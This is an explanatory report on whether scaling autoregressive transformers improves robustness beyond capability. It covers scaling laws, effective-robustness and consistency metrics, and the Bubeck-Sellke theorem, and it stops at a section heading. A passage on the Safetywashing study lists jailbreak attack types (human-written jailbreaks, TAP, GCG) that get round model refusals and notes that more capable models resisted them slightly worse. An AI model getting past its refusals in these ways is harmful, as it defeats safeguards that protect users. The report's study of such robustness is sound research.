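# Whether scaling autoregressive transformers improves robustness as well as capability

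## What scaling, robustness and capability mean

An autoregressive transformer is a neural network that produces a sequence one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it. Tokens are usually words or fragments of words, but they can also encode parts of an image or video. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are autoregressive transformers. Since 2020, developers have made these models far better at hard problems, in large part by scaling them, which means adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), training data or training compute while keeping the training recipe the same. Some forecasters of AI progress argue that larger models will also be more robust, so that they invent fewer facts, cope better when conditions change and fail less often. This is harder to test than the claim that scaling improves capability, because a model that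 improves at everything will look more robust whether or not anything else about it has changed.

### Prediction, loss and the scaling laws

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, repeats one task over a vast body of text. The network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, averaged over the text, so a lower loss is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gives it a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6.

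How the loss falls as models grow was the subject of work at OpenAI by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, provided the other two were not the bottleneck. For the number of parameters $N$, with $N_c$ a fitted constant, the law is

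$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The exponent for optimally allocated compute is about 0.050, so ten times the compute reduces the loss by roughly 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, if the curve held that far. The loss fell slowly, but so regularly over the measured range that a developer could predict a large model's loss from the losses of small ones.

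The loss cannot reach zero, since nobody can say for certain which word a stranger will write next. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant for this:

$$L(x) = L_\infty + (x_0/x)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ stands for parameters, data or compute. The constant $L_\infty$, the irreducible loss, estimates the randomness of the data, not a minimum rate of factual error. The other term is the loss that a larger model can still remove. The same form fitted images, video and mathematics problems.

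A developer with a fixed budget must divide it between a bigger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues favoured the bigger network. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same training compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, others have since reproduced the equal-growth result, although the best ratio shifts with the quality of the data. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor measure of scale, and comparing a "large" model with a "small" one means little without knowing how much text each was trained on.

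Training compute also differs from inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and that running the finished model takes about two. A model with 175 billion parameters therefore uses about 350 billion operations for each token it writes. Training is done once, but inference is repeated for every answer. A developer can increase inference compute without more training, for instance by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning or try a problem several times. If a model makes fewer mistakes because it reasons at greater length, this report does not count the gain as scaling.

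### Capability and the kinds of robustness

Capability is how well a model performs a task under ordinary test conditions, measured, for example, by the share of arithmetic problems it solves. It is related to loss but distinct from it, and Kaplan and colleagues left open how much a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks. A few months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) answered much of that question. It introduced GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model ten times the size of any comparable predecessor, and tested it alongside smaller models, down to 125 million parameters. On most tasks, performance rose fairly smoothly with size.

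Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when the task stays the same but the inputs, surroundings or adversaries change. These are quite different situations.

| Robustness to | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording and noise | The same request arrives in another form | A customer repeats a question about refunds with two typos and gets a different answer |
| Distribution shift | The data differ from those the model was trained or first tested on | A summariser tested on news articles has to handle a doctor's shorthand |
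| Adversaries | Someone designs an input to make the model fail | A spammer adds a string of odd characters to slip past a filter |
| The model's own earlier mistakes | Earlier output becomes part of the input for later output | A wrong subtotal near the top of a budget spoils every line below it |
| Missing knowledge | The model has not learned the answer | A traveller asks for the telephone number of a village bakery |

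A model can improve in one row of this table without improving in another. For example, tolerance of typing errors is little evidence of how well a model would withstand a determined attacker. Reliability is broader than any of the rows. A reliable system is robust, behaves consistently and predictably, and does limited harm when something fails.

Measuring robustness requires separating it from capability. In its tests of adversarial attacks, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) counts only the cases that a model handled correctly before the attack. Otherwise, a model might give a wrong answer under attack because it could not do the task even without one.

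A hallucination is fluent but false output, such as a telephone number for a bakery that is well formed but unassigned. Abstention is declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right; a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among all the questions that a model does not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 falsely and declines 10, its hallucination rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. A stronger model that answers 80 correctly, answers 18 falsely and declines 2 gives fewer false answers overall, but its hallucination rate is higher, at 90%.

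"World model" has two meanings. The first is an explicit simulator, a network that predicts how an environment will change. Given a few frames of a ball rolling towards the edge of a table, it generates the frames in which the ball falls. Such a simulator can be the same kind of network as a language model. Henighan and colleagues turned each frame of a short video into 256 tokens and trained a transformer to predict them in order, 16 frames at a time. A simulator hallucinates when it departs from the true dynamics, for example by leaving the ball hanging in the air. The second meaning is whatever structure inside a language model lets it answer questions about how things behave, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Brown and colleagues noted that GPT-3 had trouble with this kind of question.

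### Where the claim came from

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) is the best-known statement of the expectation that scale would cure such failings. The writer Gwern Branwen published it on 28 May 2020, the month OpenAI announced GPT-3, and argued that intelligence might need little more than simple networks and learning algorithms at sufficient scale. Branwen wrote that the problems of simple neural networks "vanish" as models, data and compute grow, and that training on a wider and harder range of tasks brings a network's behaviour steadily closer to a person's, with gains in "generalization, and robustness".

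The argument for this is that a model whose loss keeps falling must at some point stop making even rare and subtle errors, because each one raises the loss. A network learning to predict text first picks up letter frequencies, then spelling, then grammar, which are easy to learn and lower the loss a lot. The essay's examples of the errors that remain include predicting that ice cream will "melt" in a freezer, and writing a story in which a living character is dead ten sentences later. Branwen also argued that large models should learn general rules instead of many special cases. A lookup table can hold thousands of sums but not all the sums on the internet, and past a certain amount of data the simplest way to fit them is to learn arithmetic.

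The strength of this argument depends on how much avoiding each error lowers the loss. In Branwen's illustrative figures, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" lowers it by less than 0.02 bits per character, and avoiding a slip such as a character who is alive and then inexplicably dead lowers it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Those numbers can support the opposite conclusion, because training puts very little pressure on an error that adds so little to the loss, and the average loss can keep improving for a long time while the error remains. Branwen listed doubts of this kind, that a model might use its capacity to absorb ever more surface detail or might need more text than exists, but he thought GPT-3 had largely dispelled them.

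Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, were more guarded. They pointed out that the training objective "weights every token equally", regardless of which predictions matter, and thought that scaling up pure prediction would probably run into limits. GPT-3 still contradicted itself in long passages, and they did not expect it to be well calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. However, in a test of whether a pronoun referred to a person named by occupation or to someone else, the largest model was the most accurate, at 64%. It was also the only one to do better with female than with male pronouns when the occupation was the right answer. They took this as preliminary evidence that larger models are "more robust" where bias can lead to error. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single test, and the largest model still had a five-point gap between pronouns, in favour of female ones instead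 of the usual male ones.

Later that year, Henighan and colleagues suggested that many capabilities might "lie on a spectrum" that scale unlocks continuously. Howe and colleagues quoted this suggestion in 2025 and asked whether robustness follows a similar trend, and in which direction.

### Three readings of the claim

"Scale brings robustness" can mean any of three things:

1. Robustness rises with scale. Larger models fail less often than smaller ones when conditions change.
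2. Robustness rises by more than capability alone predicts. Of two models equally good under ordinary conditions, the larger one holds up better under changed ones.
3. Scale is the cause of the improvement, and not better training methods or better software around the model.

The scaling-law papers already contained evidence on whether robustness improves more than ordinary performance does. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on one collection of web pages and measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and other text. Larger models did better on all of it, but the improvement ran parallel to the improvement on the original collection. Moving to other text "incurs a constant penalty", which if anything grew very slowly with model size. Henighan and colleagues found much the same in mathematics, where they tested models on problems harder than any in the training data. Larger models solved more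 of them, but models of different sizes with the same training loss performed almost identically. On this evidence, robustness to distribution shift rises with scale, but only as much as better ordinary performance would predict. However, the models were small by later standards, and neither experiment included an attacker or a question the model could decline.

A different difficulty with the causal reading is that a new release usually differs from its predecessor in more than size. It may benefit from algorithmic progress, meaning better architectures, data or training methods at equal compute, and from a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory, checks and retries. Even the examples in *The Scaling Hypothesis* mix several causes. In one, game-playing agents did badly on new levels after training on hundreds of levels, but began to cope after training on thousands.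 This is scaling in the broad sense, because the amount of data grew, but we cannot infer from it how a larger network would have done with the original few hundred levels.

The choice between the readings matters to a forecaster because reliability often decides whether a system can work alone. Brown and colleagues gave the example of a disinformation bot whose output is sound 99% of the time and incoherent the other 1%. It saves labour, but a person still has to filter its output. If scale itself removes that last 1%, a forecaster can project spending on compute to estimate roughly when the person becomes unnecessary. If robustness only keeps pace with capability, the capability forecast will serve for both, as long as it still includes the drop in performance under unfamiliar conditions. If the gains come from training methods and scaffolds, projecting compute won't be enough, and the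 forecaster has to judge whether researchers will keep finding improvements, and how fast.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines four measures of AI progress and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who had credited the faster trend to larger pretraining runs would have extrapolated from the wrong cause.

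## How to measure robustness apart from capability

If a larger model answers more questions containing typing errors correctly than its predecessor did, it probably answers more clean questions correctly too, and that alone may account for the improvement. To find out whether scale adds robustness beyond capability, an evaluator has to estimate how a model with the same accuracy under ordinary conditions would usually perform under the changed ones. Researchers estimate this in several ways, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

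Much of the groundwork comes from research on image classifiers, which assign each photograph to a category such as "teapot". Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, under 213 test conditions. They use two imaginary models to show why a higher score on a shifted test doesn't necessarily mean greater robustness. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and model B scores 90% and 76%. B is a point ahead on the shifted test only because it started higher, since its score fell 14 points and A's fell five.

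Most of the apparent robustness of real classifiers came from their higher accuracy on the original test. One of the shifted tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. Across 78 classifiers with no special training for robustness, accuracy on the original photographs predicted accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly. Better architectures did better on the new photographs by about as much as their accuracy on the original ones predicted.

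Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended this to more than 3,000 trained models and to more practical shifts, such as satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras. In one set of experiments they varied model size, training time and the amount of training data, roughly as developers do when they scale a language model. All three changes moved models along the line that linked ordinary to shifted accuracy, so shifted accuracy rose only as much as the gain in ordinary accuracy predicted. The experiments used small images and models far simpler than a language model, so they show only that this can happen.

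### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues turned the line into a measure. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the accuracy of a model $f$ on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted test. Effective robustness is the shifted accuracy minus what the standard accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

The baseline $\beta$ comes from a set of ordinary models. The evaluator plots each one's shifted accuracy against its standard accuracy, fits a line, and reads off the expected value for the model in question. The line is straight only after a transformation of both accuracies:

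$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. It is 0 at an accuracy of 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so it stretches the scale near the top, where gaining one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors. It also keeps the fitted line from predicting an accuracy above 100%, which a line fitted to plain percentages could do. Taori and colleagues chose the logit because it gave the best fit.

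A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. A technique can give a model positive effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both the standard and shifted tests, so Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is the model's shifted accuracy with the technique minus its shifted accuracy without it. One example is adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail. On a test that used the hardest of several nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Their relative robustness, averaged for one common architecture, was minus 8.5 points, which means the technique made those classifiers less accurate on the video frames.

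Only training on larger and more varied datasets produced positive effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, the loss of accuracy shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5, and one classifier trained on 300 million images showed no gain at all. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, accuracy changed but effective robustness did not, which suggests that variety mattered more than volume. This complicates the claim about scale, because a developer who collects ten times as much text usually also gets new kinds of text.

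*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) attributes the linear trend to the similarity of the models. A more accurate classifier gets right nearly everything that a less accurate one does. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, the chance that the weaker of a pair was right on a photograph and the stronger wrong was always below 9%, and it was below 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. Mania and Sra prove that the accuracies of such models must lie close to a line, provided that the shift does not change the frequency of each kind of case too much. Without that condition, the result fails. They construct three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% that score 50%, 90% and 90% after a large shift, even though each still gets right everything the weaker ones do.

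Some real shifts also depart from the linear trend. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. No baseline can predict the score well in such a case, so an effective robustness calculated from one would mean little.

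Measured robustness also depends on which test counts as ordinary. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet classifiers with models trained on captioned web images. The caption-trained models seemed more robust when the ordinary test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet classifiers seemed more robust when it was captioned images. In each case, the group that seemed more robust had not trained on the data used for the ordinary test, so its accuracy on that test understated its ability. When Shi and colleagues fitted a baseline to both tests together, the average effective robustness of one group of caption-trained models fell from 6.0 points to zero.

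Their correction requires knowing what data every model was trained on, and they note that it does not directly apply to models with private training data. That rules out most leading language models. An evaluator can still calculate effective robustness for them, but the result will depend partly on which benchmark the evaluator chose as the ordinary one.

### Ratios and attack success rates

A simpler correction divides accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use this ratio for agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tools such as browsers and databases:

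$$R = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{perturbed}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_0},\ 1\right)$$

One measure of robustness divides the number of tasks an agent completes under a changed condition by the number it completes normally. This ratio is calculated separately for failing tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions. For example, an agent that completes 80 tasks normally and 72 with reworded instructions has a ratio of 0.9. Calculating the ratio doesn't require data from other models or a fitted line, so a company can do it for a single agent it is considering deploying.

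The cap at 1 stops an agent from earning extra credit when it happens to do better under perturbation, but it also means that chance variation can pull the score below 1 and never push it above. This matters on small tests, and one of the two benchmarks Rabanser and colleagues used had only 26 tasks after they removed those with known errors. The score can also be misleading when starting accuracy is low, because an agent that completes only the easiest tenth of its tasks gets a perfect score if it still completes them when someone rewords the instructions.

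For deliberate attacks, Howe and colleagues use the attack success rate, which is the share of a model's originally correct answers that the attack makes wrong. If the attack never corrects a wrong answer, this rate is one minus the ratio of accuracy after the attack to accuracy before it. For example, if a spam filter classifies 80 emails correctly and is still right on 60 of them after an attack, the attack success rate is 25% and the ratio is 0.75.

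Counting only initially correct cases does not completely remove the effect of capability. Taori and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier video study, which measured how often a classifier that recognised an object in the central frame also recognised it in neighbouring frames. They argue that a more accurate classifier is still more likely to get the neighbouring frames right. One reason may be that a more capable model gets more cases right by a comfortable margin rather than narrowly.

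The selection also gives each model a different test. A weak model is tested on the easy cases it managed to get right, and a strong model on those plus many harder ones. (The hallucination rate selects in the opposite direction, since it counts only questions that a model did not answer correctly, and a strong model's failures are mostly on hard questions.) The comparison is cleanest when the models' ordinary accuracies are close. In Howe and colleagues' spam task, the smallest model of one family classified 98% of emails correctly before any attack, and the largest 99%. In their test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the smallest refused 56% beforehand and the largest 98%, so the two faced the attack on very different sets of requests. An evaluator can reduce the problem by comparing models only on cases that both got right, but this leaves out the cases that only the stronger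 model got right.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical small model answers 70% of questions correctly under normal conditions and 55% after a shift, while a large one falls from 90% to 80%. The large model is more robust whether we measure the points lost (10 versus 15) or the share of accuracy kept (89% versus 79%).

If we now fit a logit baseline through the small model with a slope of 1, we assume that the shift multiplies every model's odds of a right answer by the same factor. The small model's odds fell from 7:3 to 11:9, a factor of 11/21, or about 0.52. The same factor would take the large model's odds from 9:1 to about 4.7:1, which is an accuracy of 82.5%. The large model scored only 80%, so its effective robustness is minus 2.5 points, and it now looks slightly less robust than its capability predicts.

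Each calculation is correct, but the measures use different assumptions about how well an equally robust model would have done from a starting accuracy of 90%.

| What the shift does to an equally robust model | Expected score of the large model | Actual score minus expected |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the same share of its accuracy | 70.7% | +9.3 points |
| Removes the same number of points | 75.0% | +5.0 points |
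| Multiplies its odds by the same factor | 82.5% | −2.5 points |
| Multiplies its errors by the same factor | 85.0% | −5.0 points |

The disagreement arises because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model with high accuracy starts with few errors. The shift doubled the large model's errors from 10 to 20 per hundred questions and raised the small model's by half, from 30 to 45. The large model therefore looks more robust than the small one if the drop is measured relative to initial accuracy, but less robust if it is measured relative to the initial error rate.

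The sign of the effective robustness depends on the slope, which two models are not enough to estimate. With a slope of 0.8, the baseline predicts 78.3% and the large model is 1.7 points above it. The sign changes at a slope of about 0.88. Taori and colleagues could estimate the slope because they had 78 ordinary classifiers, but an evaluator with three sizes of one language model largely has to assume it. Sampling error adds uncertainty, since a score of 80% on a test of 1,000 questions has a margin of about 2.5 points either way, which is as large as the whole effect.

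The right measure depends on what someone needs to know. A manager whose staff correct every failure by hand needs the plain accuracy after the shift, because 20 failures per hundred take less work to correct than 45, whatever caused them. The same manager can use the drop in points to estimate how many extra staff to have ready when conditions worsen. The ratio suits a company that already relies on a system and wants to know what share of the service will survive a disruption. A security team needs the attack success rate, because an attacker gains nothing by attacking an email that the filter already misclassifies. Effective robustness suits a researcher who asks whether scale contributes anything beyond capability.

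If we treat scaling as the technique, its relative robustness here is +25 points, because shifted accuracy rose from 55% to 80%. Its effective robustness is −2.5 points. Scaling has made the model much more dependable under the shift, but the model's higher capability would predict all of that improvement.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

The same difficulty arises when nothing in the task changes and the agent simply tries again. An agent may issue a refund on one attempt and refuse it on the next. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with outcome consistency. They run each of $T$ tasks several times, write $p_t$ for the share of successes on task $t$, and average a score over the tasks:

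$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{(2p_1-1)^2 + (2p_2-1)^2 + \cdots + (2p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$. A task the model always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task it passes half the time scores 0.

Agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. Suppose two agents have 60% accuracy, but one always completes the same 60% of tasks while the other has a 60% chance on every task. The predictable agent has a consistency of 1 and the erratic one has 0.04. A company could give the predictable agent the tasks it can do and send the rest to staff, but it could not do that with the erratic agent.

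Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but outcome consistency is not fully independent of it. If an agent that always failed a task learns to complete it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, and returns to 1 only when the agent succeeds every time. An agent that is steadily learning hard tasks will therefore seem to become less reliable before it masters them.

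An agent's average accuracy $a$ also sets a minimum consistency of $(2a-1)^2$, which is zero at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent is trivially consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. That is a good reason to measure consistency separately, but it does not make changes in consistency independent of changes in capability. The number of runs also affects the score. With the five runs per task that they used, an agent that has a 50% chance of succeeding on each run would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0.

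An older pair of measures asks how several attempts combine. Programmers have long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits code that comes with automatic tests, because the tests can pick out the attempt that worked. A customer service agent has no such filter, since every attempt affects a real customer. For that setting Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. If an agent completes a task in $c$ of $n$ trials, the unbiased estimates, averaged over tasks, are

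$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For a task with eight successes in ten trials, pass@3 is 100%, because any three trials must include a success. Pass^3 is 47%.

The gap between the two measures widens as $k$ grows, and pass^k can fall quickly. When Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024 on simulated requests to an online shop, it completed 61% of tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, the figure for eight attempts would have been 2%. The agent was therefore reliable on some tasks and failed sometimes or almost always on others. Neither the average success rate nor an estimate that treated all tasks as equally hard would have shown this difference.

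Pass^k rises with capability, since an agent that never succeeds scores zero. To correct for this, *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a successor of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the success rate on single attempts. This removes only part of the effect, because if an agent has the same chance $p$ of success on every task, the ratio is $p^2$, which is 0.81 at 90% accuracy and 0.36 at 60%. *SEATauBench* calls the ratio a measure of robustness, but "consistency" would be more exact because the task stays the same between attempts.

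Two invented agents show how these measures can conflict. On ten tasks, the old agent always completes five and always fails the other five. The new agent always completes the same five and completes each of the others half the time.

| Measure | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single attempt | 50% | 75% |
| Pass@3 | 50% | 94% |
| Pass^3 | 50% | 56% |
| Pass^3 divided by single-attempt accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 |
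| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The new agent is at least as good as the old one on every task and better on half of them, but it is only half as consistent. Someone who can check each result should prefer the new agent. It would also do just as well on the five tasks the old agent never gets wrong, though someone who can't check results might reasonably keep the old agent for those. A report of falling consistency is therefore hard to interpret without each task's success rate.

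### Correlation with general capability

These corrections apply to one test at a time. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines many tests together to find which ones mostly measure general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress in safety.

Ren and colleagues first gave each model a single capability score. They converted the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics to a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most across models. For the 26 chat models in the study, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, which they scored so that higher meant safer. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree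 completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Ren and colleagues regarded correlations under 0.40 as low.

| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same kind of task with stronger attacks | 0.46 |
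| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get round a model's refusals | −0.31 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model writes and refines | −0.43 |
| GCG | Strings of characters that an algorithm optimises to defeat refusals | −0.28 |

Scores on the fixed tests of adversarial robustness largely tracked capability, but more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. Image classifiers showed a similar split. Their ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of difficult photographs, but −0.42 with resistance to an attack that alters each image to make the classifier fail.

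The way researchers build fixed tests probably explains much of this. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one network, ResNet-50, misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while stronger ones gained at least eight points on it for every point of ordinary accuracy. A set of one model's mistakes is adversarial for that model but just a hard test for its successors. Adapting the attack to each new model avoids this problem.

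Ren and colleagues tested chat models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and found that the correlation between calibration and accuracy depended on the formula used to measure calibration. The correlation was only 0.20 for the root-mean-square calibration error, which measures calibration alone. It was 0.96 for the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, and so mixes calibration with accuracy. In the score's simplest form, where lower is better, a model that is right 95% of the time and always says 95% gets 0.05, while a model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% gets 0.24, though both are perfectly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score as their overall measure of an agent's predictability, so an agent that already succeeds more than half the time can improve its score just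 by succeeding more often.

The study is dated, because its strongest models were of the same generation as Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, and developers have since changed how they train models to resist jailbreaks. The models also came from several developers with different safety training, so the correlations cannot isolate the effect of size. The study used jailbreak prompts that attackers had prepared against other models, and optimising an attack for each model might have produced a different ranking.

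An improvement on a robustness test can be real even if the test correlates strongly with capability. If a larger model correctly interprets a misspelled request that its predecessor misinterpreted, the customer gets the right answer, whether or not the model has also become better at mathematics. A rank correlation also does not measure the size of the improvement. It would be 1 whether each more capable model scored fifty points higher than the last on a robustness test or only a tenth of a point higher.

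Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They expect a safety property that correlates strongly with capability to improve in more capable models, even where current ones struggle, and they advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist. They object to a developer who has only trained a bigger model presenting the result as safety research. A strong correlation is useful to forecasters because it suggests that a forecast of capability will also predict that kind of robustness. Among the study's base models, which had no chat training, capability had a correlation of 0.965 with training compute. This supports the view that larger models cope better with typos, paraphrases and old trick questions, but not that they resist jailbreaks better, because the correlation for jailbreaks was weak and in the opposite direction.

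## What mathematics says about model size and unavoidable error

Unlike tests, which compare existing models, a theorem can cover every model of a given size, including those nobody has trained yet, but only where its assumptions hold. The best-known theorem on scale and robustness shows that a small model cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Other results concern errors that persist at any size because the training data or the question lacks the information needed to avoid them.

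### Why smooth fitting takes many parameters

The theorem treats robustness as smoothness, which means that a small change to the input never changes the output by much. The Lipschitz constant measures this. For a function $f$, it is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. Suppose a network looks at a handwritten digit and outputs 1 for a "3" and −1 for an "8", on a scale where two unrelated images lie a distance of about 1 apart. To drag the output from 1 down to 0, an attacker has to move the image by at least $1/L$. If $L$ is 2, that is half the distance to an unrelated image. If $L$ is 100, a hundredth of the distance may be enough, and a person might not notice the change.

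By an old rule of thumb, fitting $n$ data points takes about $n$ parameters, just as solving $n$ equations takes $n$ unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about $d$ times as many, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of each input, such as the pixels of an image. For a model with $p$ parameters that fits its training data below the noise level,

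$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \tilde\Omega\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error that would remain even if we knew the true relation between inputs and labels, because some labels are random or wrong. The gap $\epsilon$ is how far the training error falls below that level, which can happen only if the model has memorised some of the noise. The symbol $\tilde\Omega$ means the bound omits constants and logarithmic factors. If we treat those factors as 1 and also set $\epsilon/\sigma$ to 1, a model with 60,000 parameters that fits 60,000 examples in 100 dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. With six million parameters, the minimum drops to 1.

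The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise, that the parameters are not astronomically large, and that a small change in them makes only a small change in the output. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. Under isoperimetry, any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs:

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

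Here $c$ is a constant that depends on the distribution. Gaussian points and points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

The proof starts with a single function, chosen before seeing the data, and random labels of +1 or −1. Because the function is nearly constant, either the share of inputs where it outputs +1 or the share where it outputs −1 is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that it matches all $n$ labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. Adding up their chances gives at most about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging that condition gives the bound.

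Bubeck and Sellke also compared the theorem with real image collections, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". The main difficulty is deciding which dimension to use. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, so the relevant dimension is an effective one, well below the pixel count.

| | MNIST (handwritten digits) | ImageNet (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
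| Images | 60,000 | 14 million |
| Values per image | 784 | About 200,000 |
| Effective dimension assumed | 15 to 150 | About 2,000 |
| Parameters needed, by the theorem | 1 to 10 million | 10 to 100 billion |
| Parameters in robustly trained networks | 0.2 to 3 million | 0.1 to 1 billion |

The digit figures come from experiments by Madry and colleagues, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. The old rule of thumb would have given a figure in the tens of thousands. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust models might not yet exist because the networks of 2021 were too small. The uncertainty about the data's dimension is large enough to reverse that conclusion. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would put the requirement at about 560 million parameters, and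 some networks of the time already had that many. However, they doubt that such estimates carry over directly to their setting.

Size is necessary here but not sufficient. Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters can be enough for a smooth fit by constructing a function that stores every training example and places a smooth bump around each. Its output is right near the stored examples and zero everywhere else. This function has a small Lipschitz constant and fits the training data perfectly, but it would be useless on a new image. The theorem also does not imply that ordinary training will find a smooth function when one exists. And the bound does not apply to a small model if its developer stops training before it starts to fit the noise.

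### Weaker assumptions and new data

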